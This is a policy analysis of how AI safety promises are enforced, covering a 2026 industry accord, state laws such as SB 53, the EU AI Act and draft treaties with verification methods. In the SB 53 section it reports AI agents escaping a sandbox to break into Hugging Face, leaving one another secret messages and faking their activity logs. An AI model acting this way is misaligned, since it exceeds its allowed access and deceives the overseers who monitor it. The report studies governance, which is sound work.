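Grant conditions cannot cover the whole market. Many companies buy DNA without federal money, as ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) points out, and some laboratories make it on their own benchtop machines. ARI wants Congress to authorise rules that cover them all. In a June 2026 letter, reproduced in HEAL Security's *Open Letter*, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

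A law would remove the advantage suppliers gain by skipping the checks, so careful companies have a commercial reason to want one. ARI also cites a British analysis that put the security benefits at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. That estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how often screening prevents an attack.

### What the 2026 accord has and lacks

Outside inspection, consequences for failure, a credible threat of regulation, and damage that spreads from one company to the rest each appear in at least one of these cases. They are weakest in the gene synthesis scheme, and the 2026 accord resembles that scheme more than either of the other two.

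| | Nuclear operators | Bangladesh Accord | Gene synthesis | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and experts from other operators | Engineers working for the scheme | No regular outside inspectors; suppliers vouch for themselves | An auditor or evaluator that the company engages |
| Who sees the result | The company, its insurer and, for some matters, the NRC | Anyone | Customers can see which suppliers have vouched for themselves | A committee of the company's board |
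| What a bad result costs | Higher premiums, embarrassment, a complaint to the board | Factories lose customers; brands face arbitration | Suppliers that don't screen lose federally funded customers, if the grant rule applies | Nothing specified |
| What stands behind it | A regulator that can close a plant | A contract that courts can enforce | A framework that officials have not replaced | General laws, such as those against deception |

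#### Outside inspection

The accord comes closest to the stronger schemes on inspection, since an outsider will at least look at each company's controls. But a nuclear plant does not choose its INPO team or write the standards that the team applies. The six signatories could copy this by paying into a joint body that sets common standards and assigns an auditor to each company. They could discuss this at the regular meetings on standards that they have already promised to hold.

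AI companies would find it harder to inspect one another than the nuclear companies did. In 1979 most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from Ohio could tour a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would make the plant lose customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could pick up methods worth a great deal of money, so the joint body would need its own expert staff, which is expensive. INPO has about 375 people, including those on long-term loan, and a budget of about $110 million to cover fewer than 100 American reactors, while CAISI's budget is $10 million.

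INPO's inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like, because designs change slowly and operators can count unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses in much the same way each year. AI auditors have no such record. A safeguard that was adequate for one model may be useless for its successor a few months later, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its standards and visit far more often than every two years.

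#### Secrecy and the cost of failure

INPO argues that secrecy makes its inspections better, because staff speak more frankly when they know their words won't appear in a newspaper. The same is probably true at AI companies, which is a fair reason to keep full audit reports private. But INPO's reports go to an insurer that can raise premiums, and INPO can take a complaint to people above the chief executive. The Bangladesh Accord needed powerful private readers less because it published its findings.

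The 2026 accord keeps audits private and doesn't give them to any outsider who could act on them. The board committee can act, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that directors matter. However, the directors in that case heard the criticism from an outside body backed by the whole industry while their plant was idle, whereas an AI company's directors will hear it from an auditor the company can replace, while its models are still on sale.

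Signatories could create consequences for failure without waiting for a law, by agreeing to send audit results to their insurers or to accept arbitration if they miss a deadline. Arbitration would require them to decide who could bring a claim. The unions in Bangladesh represented the people who would die if a building collapsed. Nobody has a similar mandate to speak for the possible victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, although large customers or a government agency might be suitable claimants.

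#### The threat of regulation

The Peach Bottom case is a good reason to doubt that private pressure is enough without a regulator behind it. The Bangladesh Accord is a partial exception. The country's inspectors had failed to prevent the disaster, and brands signed mainly under pressure from unions, campaigners and shoppers. Courts and arbitrators then enforced the agreement, as a regulator might have done. A voluntary scheme can therefore work without a strong regulator if its members sign something enforceable, which the six AI companies did not do.

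The threat of a new federal AI law looked weak when the six AI companies signed their accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. Gene synthesis shows how a weaker threat can give companies less reason to comply. Suppliers had good reason to prepare when grants were about to depend on screening, but less reason once officials were almost a year past their own deadline.

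The US government has one power over AI developers that resembles the NRC's, the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026. But the NRC regulates through licences and published rules, so an operator knows what could get a reactor closed. The government has never tied export controls to the accord's promises, so a company might fear the controls and still see no link between them and hiring an auditor.

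#### Shared damage

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to a fear that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power throughout the country. The Price-Anderson Act can also require the owners of all the other reactors to help pay an accident's victims if damages exceed the insurance of the plant at fault. Each owner can owe more than $150 million per reactor. An operator therefore has a direct interest in how well a distant plant trains its staff.

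AI developers share some of this risk. If investigators traced a catastrophe to one company's model, all developers would probably face strict laws. But after a smaller failure, such as one developer's agents breaking into somebody's servers, its rivals may gain customers, and no law makes them pay towards the damage. Governments could create a stronger common interest by requiring developers to insure one another against very large losses, as American reactor owners do. Careful companies would then have a reason to demand to see the others' audit results.

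Such an arrangement would still leave out developers abroad and anyone running a downloaded model. INPO can cover the whole American nuclear industry in large part because nobody may operate a reactor there without a licence, and a reactor can't be copied. The Bangladesh Accord faced a similar gap. It had no authority over factory owners, so it worked through the brands whose orders they needed. Banks, hospitals and government departments could likewise refuse to buy from an AI developer that won't show them its audit. That would put pressure on any developer that wanted their business, including non-signatories, but it wouldn't affect models that people can download for free.

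## Which AI laws turn a company's promises into duties?

A legislature can bind every large developer at once, while a bank or hospital that demands an audit can set terms only for its own purchases. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union has been able to penalize breaches of its AI Act's rules for such models since August 2026. All four laws build on the safety frameworks that companies first promised voluntarily. Each company writes its own framework, and the law attaches consequences to it.

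### How a statute makes a promise binding

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before each launch, virologists will test whether the new model can help with biological weapons, but then launches one without the test. This would break the Seoul commitments, which specify no consequence. California's attorney general could also sue the developer for up to $1 million under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026.

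SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions the company takes, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must describe the company's approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. For example, a company that rarely uses outside assessors can meet the requirement on that subject by saying so in its framework.

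The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how the company manages them, and whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban might well cover a signatory of the 2026 accord that announced it had hired an auditor when it had only talked to two firms. California's attorney general would need to show only that the claim was materially false and concerned the management of catastrophic risk, while the FTC would have to show that it was likely to mislead customers and affect their choices.

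SB 53 could also make the accord's four layers of checks legally binding. If a signatory copied them into its California framework, failing to carry them out would break state law. Signatories don't have to do this, and their lawyers might advise against it.

The main weakness of turning a company's promises into duties is that a company liable for breaking its framework has a reason to put less in it. A prosecutor could much more easily prove a breach of "We will not release a model that passes test X" than of "we will apply appropriate mitigations." In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the law raises obligation but may lower precision. A company can also weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful on those terms.

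Still, as with the Seoul commitments, there is a case for letting companies write the content, since a statute that named particular tests would soon be out of date. California's legislators also found that frameworks had already become normal practice among the major developers, but that some companies' reporting was too patchy to be useful. A law that requires them all to publish, and penalizes lying, addresses that problem fairly directly.

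### California, New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. New York finalized its text in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July. The main terms are similar enough that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

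| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same revenue test | Same revenue test |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required for significant safety incidents |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
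| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

New York's maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the state cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators had already cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while it was still a bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

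California counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross this threshold, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If a developer learned to use less computing power to train models that were better at hacking, the law could stop applying to it even as its models became more dangerous. The law also excludes specialised biology models, however much computing power their training used. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

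California's law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, unless the help consists of information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

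The cyber definition in California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack by a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." A criminal who directs a model step by step through a hospital's network is supervising it, so that attack appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. If he gives the model a target and leaves it to work alone, the attack is probably covered. Much of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November came from people using models as tools, and SB 53 does little to address those attacks. New York's final text adopted some of California's key definitions, and Illinois based its law in large part on those of California and New York.

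A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue rules under the RAISE Act, so it could make vague duties more precise without new legislation. This power may matter more than New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. California gave its attorney general no comparable power.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Its law requires an independent third party to audit compliance every year, starting in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, which brings the audits forward by about a year, but companies covered by the Illinois law would have needed an auditor anyway. Illinois enacted its requirement almost three months before the accord, so the accord was not the first to call for outside audits.

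### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

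OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it released with the model. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

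OpenAI may have been right about what it meant. But the dispute shows a practical problem with making a company's own document into law. The company wrote the ambiguous sentence and also explained it, in a report released with the product. A judge could still reject that explanation, since courts routinely interpret ambiguous documents. But nobody has publicly asked a judge to do so, and the Midas Project can't, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

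In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

A reportable "critical safety incident" in California has to meet one of four definitions. The first three are tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk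 of catastrophe.

California's AI law excludes deception only when it occurs during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, METR's finding came out that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, so it is uncertain whether the law covers it, but the question is less clear-cut than the hearing suggested.

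The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California State Assembly, amendments made while SB 53 was before the legislature limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Near misses therefore usually go unreported, although regulators could learn the most from them with the least harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

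Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI opposed both bills, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

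When California did go to court, it relied on older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta's office alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times in tests, as the company admitted to investigators, but that it told the public about only 27 of these escapes.

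The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total can grow quickly if a court counts a violation for every customer whom a false statement reached. At that rate, 400 violations would match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for money. Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law, within limits. Four of them, including Public Citizen, rely on it in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants.

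No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. One year is a short time to judge a law, and this one may have had less visible effects, since it requires companies to publish frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The state keeps those summaries confidential, but from 2027 it will publish an annual report on incidents with the companies' names removed.

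### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union also lets companies write their own frameworks, but a regulator can reject them. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act classes the most capable models as presenting "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

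The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. "Cyberattacks" here includes help to human attackers, so the Code covers criminals who use AI to carry out an attack, a case that California's definition seems to miss. The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluation and sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

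Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code, so signing is a promise about how they will comply. A company that signs can point to the Code to show that it is meeting its duties. One that refuses has to show the Commission that it meets them in some other way, and it will probably face more questions. Companies therefore have a reason to sign that does not depend on goodwill.

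Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal, whereas a company that doesn't join the White House accord has no obligations under it.

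Signatories still set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, as in California, but they must send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this is far more delegation than in any of the voluntary pacts.

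So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that requests about safety, security and copyright went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. These may have been separate rounds. A company can be fined solely for giving false or misleading answers, which distinguishes the requests from a journalist's questions or the Future of Life Institute's survey.

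By November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

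That warning is reasonable because the Commission has few people to check those declarations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). INPO has about ten times as many people to inspect American nuclear plants.

### Federal law

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, the day the six companies signed the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Supporters of voluntary pacts can argue that the accord was worth taking because no law was available that day. Critics can respond that it also gave senators who opposed the bill a defense against accusations of doing nothing.

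Proposals in Congress go further than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September, would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, Mills reports. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for one violation would pass California's maximum on the fifth day and reach $7.5 million after 30 days. Unlike a single capped fine, a daily penalty also gives a company a reason to fix the problem quickly.

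In November, Amodei, whose company had signed the accord, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would apply earlier in a model's development than any law now in force. The state laws do not let officials stop anything, and the EU's powers mainly concern models that companies put on the market.

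David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable because evaluators and paperwork cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But it applies to some parts of Amodei's plan more than others. A waiting period before a stronger model can build the next one would most restrict whichever company was ahead, which is often Anthropic. An exemption like the states' $500 million revenue test would spare start-ups most of the cost. The objection is strongest against rules that would make large companies' existing practices the legal minimum for everyone, and Congress could check any bill for such rules without rejecting the rest of it.

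The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that tried to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act shortly afterwards. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down.

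In a less-noticed concession to Washington, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. A voluntary agreement could therefore cancel part of a legal duty. For example, if a company signed a testing contract with CAISI that kept certain results secret, it might not have to publish those results in California.

SB 53 also lets California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document on incident reporting, if it is at least about as strict as SB 53. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, and breaking it then violates California law. The Super Intelligence Force's October instruction on reporting incidents has no legal force of its own, but it might gain some this way if California judged it strict enough and a developer chose to follow it.

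The legislators who wrote the state laws still want voluntary promises too. On 4 September, Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). A pact could start at once, while two of their three laws had not yet taken effect.

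### What one breach would cost

A rough way to compare these arrangements is to multiply the largest fine for a breach by the chance that someone detects and punishes it. Suppose a company the size of Meta, which had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025, promises to test each new frontier model for help with biological weapons and then launches one without testing it. Nobody knows the chance of detection, so the table uses an assumed 10% for every arrangement, along with the maximum legal fine.

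| Arrangement | Largest fine for one violation | Assumed chance of detection and punishment | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 accord | $0 | 10% | $0 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| EU AI Act | About $6 billion (3% of $201 billion) | 10% | About $600 million |

The accord carries no fine, so the expected fine would stay at zero even if detection improved. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company of this size takes in about every two and a half minutes. If the tests cost $5 million, the company would save money by skipping them and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Adding the maximum first fines in New York and Illinois would bring the total to $3 million.

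The European figure is too high as a prediction, since the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first breach. But at a 10% chance of detection, a fine of $50 million, less than 1% of the maximum, would be enough to cancel out the $5 million saving. Even if the Commission were 100 times less likely than California to catch the breach, the maximum fine would still have an expected value of about $6 million, or 60 times California's.

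The chance of detection would differ in practice. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, so a company that skipped its biological tests would have to leave a visible gap or lie, and lying would be a separate violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a breach to the attorney general. From 2028, the Illinois audits should make a skipped test harder to hide. The accord's auditors might notice one too, but they would report it to the company's board.

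It is also unclear how violations would be counted. California's attorney general might treat an untested model as one violation or argue that it is several, and no court has ruled on the question.

Fines also leave out much of what a company would lose through a breach. An investigation takes up engineers' and executives' time, and it can uncover documents that customers and shareholders then use in their own lawsuits. The Commission can restrict a model's access to a market of about 450 million people, which could easily cost a developer more than the fine. Large customers may leave, and so may safety researchers, who are hard to replace. Some of these losses would also follow a broken promise under the accord if anyone found out, so the accord has some deterrent effect. A law makes them more likely because officials who can demand documents can establish what happened.

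The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. California's maximum fine is one-thousandth of the law's property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, and it goes to the state, not to the victims. A company that considered only the fine would spend far too little on preventing a catastrophe. Victims could sue for their losses, but they would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and a company facing claims from a large epidemic might go bankrupt long before paying them.

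## What would an international AI safety treaty bind that a voluntary pact does not?

State and European laws bind only the developers within their jurisdiction. A treaty could reach further, because each government that joined would have to control every developer on its territory, including those that had made no voluntary commitments. No treaty in force does this for frontier models. The strong treaties are proposals that no government has adopted, so any comparison with the 2026 accord, which six companies have signed, relies on drafts that have never been negotiated.

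### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders expect AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would not develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so.

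The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that, so the working rules limit the computing power used in training. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 arithmetic operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs permission. Above 10^24, training is illegal, and the treaty presumes that anyone who does it without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10^23.

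These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better methods will make models trained within the limit more capable over time.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored set could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take years.

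Better training methods would weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years it would be a ninth of what it was, so 16 chips could do in about 81 days what used to take them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, and work on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to police, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the work.

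Before a training run that needs permission, the developer's government would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, so either country could block a run by the other's companies. The treaty's technical staff could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

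#### What would follow a breach

A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The treaty's Executive Council could then call for an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

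As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. These actions would have to be proportionate and end once the threat ended. Members would agree in advance not to treat them as aggression.

The Council is the weakest part of this procedure. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to order such an inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Findings of a violation seem to need the same agreement. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty delegates a great deal of authority over small countries and much less over the two that matter most. Inspectors would still be permanently stationed at declared sites, and both powers would keep spying on each other. But if one refused an inspection, the other would have to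 decide by itself whether to act. Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt that either country would leave its security to an international body.

The draft would also allow Protective Actions against countries that had never joined, which is legally doubtful. It relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers would not accept that training a model is close to an armed attack. A treaty can't remove the rights of a state that has not consented to it. The draft's milder measure, refusing to sell AI chips to non-members, has a much stronger legal basis.

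Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that developers will learn to control their models in time, could reasonably disagree. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

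### Narrower proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, which would let training continue until somebody found a specific danger. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This resembles the Seoul promise to stop, but the institutes would decide when a company had to stop, rather than the company itself.

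Scher and colleagues object to waiting for warning signs because tests may miss a dangerous ability, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. This objection is serious for the risk that a model escapes human control, but weaker for cyber and biological misuse, where testers can often measure the danger before release, as AISI did with its cyber ranges. A conditional treaty would also require much less of governments at the start.

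Other campaigners want governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI to do. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories left governments to choose the lines. A ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons would be an obvious candidate, but somebody would have to define how much help is too much.

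*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to put each new frontier model through agreed tests of how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before deploying the model on a large scale. The companies in the 2023 commitments promised similar tests, but a treaty would add a common standard, a duty to reduce unmanageable risks, and a way for one country to check that another's developers had complied.

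### How one country could check another

If the United States and China adopted that testing rule, each would worry that the other's developers were faking their tests or keeping a second model in an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND, describe how inspectors could address both worries for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

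#### Locating the chips

Inspectors would start with the factories, because they could record most new AI chips at a small number of plants and follow them to their buyers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry is growing, however, so inspectors would need access there too.

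Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Governments could look for them using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their own treaty covers any site with more than 16, so some of the sites it covers may be quite difficult to find. The testing rule would be easier to enforce because it concerns only very large projects.

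#### Declaring the work

Each operator would then declare what its chips had been used for, such as training a named model or answering customers' questions. Under the testing rule, the developer would also declare the model's test results. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had tested the same model it deployed. Otherwise, it could test a harmless model and deploy a different one.

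#### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors can check a declaration by repeating parts of a training run. They choose a few parts without warning, run the same code on the same data, and see whether they get the same result. They also measure how much computing the whole site has done, for example from its power use.

Suppose a company declares a training run and some work serving customers that together account for 70% of the computing its site appears to have done. The missing 30% might be a secret project, but the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that its engineers had used the chips inefficiently. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work should have run, which is a research problem that Baker and colleagues list. Inspectors would also need ways to recognise code and data designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work.

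Another method is to attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared work. Training requires much more traffic than running a finished model, at least with 2025 methods. A treaty could also limit the speed of the cables so that a group of chips could run existing models but not train a large new one.

#### Protecting secrets

A developer's code and model weights are worth a great deal of money, and some data centres are used for military work, so no government would let a rival's inspectors copy the code or weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computer clusters that both sides have examined and guard together. The developer's files would go in, the tests would run inside, and only the result would come out, such as whether the model had passed.

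Both sides would have to trust the machines in that room. A chip can contain a hidden flaw that leaks data or falsifies a result, so inspectors need a way to compare a finished chip with its published design. MIRI's draft relies more on rules than on machines. Inspectors would have supervised access to all the training data for a monitored run, but the site would log what they viewed, and they could not remove storage devices.

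#### What is ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate methods, which they call layers. If a government evaded one, another might still catch it.

| Method | What inspectors learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some features are common, but rival states could not yet trust them |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Engineers still have to build and test suitable devices and software |
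| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis and tamper-proofing need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about cheating | Ready to use; results depend on who knows and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Simple to start; skilled liars may get through |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

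Governments could therefore start with people and add the technology later, but that probably wouldn't give them enough assurance to accept a rule that might make one of them lose its lead in AI. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has built a full system and tested it against attacks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a state cheating in secret, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such controls exist, their treaty would need on-site inspectors or chips that are switched off.

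Verification has its own dangers. A government could use interviews to intimidate scientists, or a remote off switch to disable a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues want to require several parties to approve any use of such a switch, and to exempt small projects from verification.

### Why misuse is harder to verify than training

All these methods work best on large operations. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and several months, but misusing a finished model may take only one computer.

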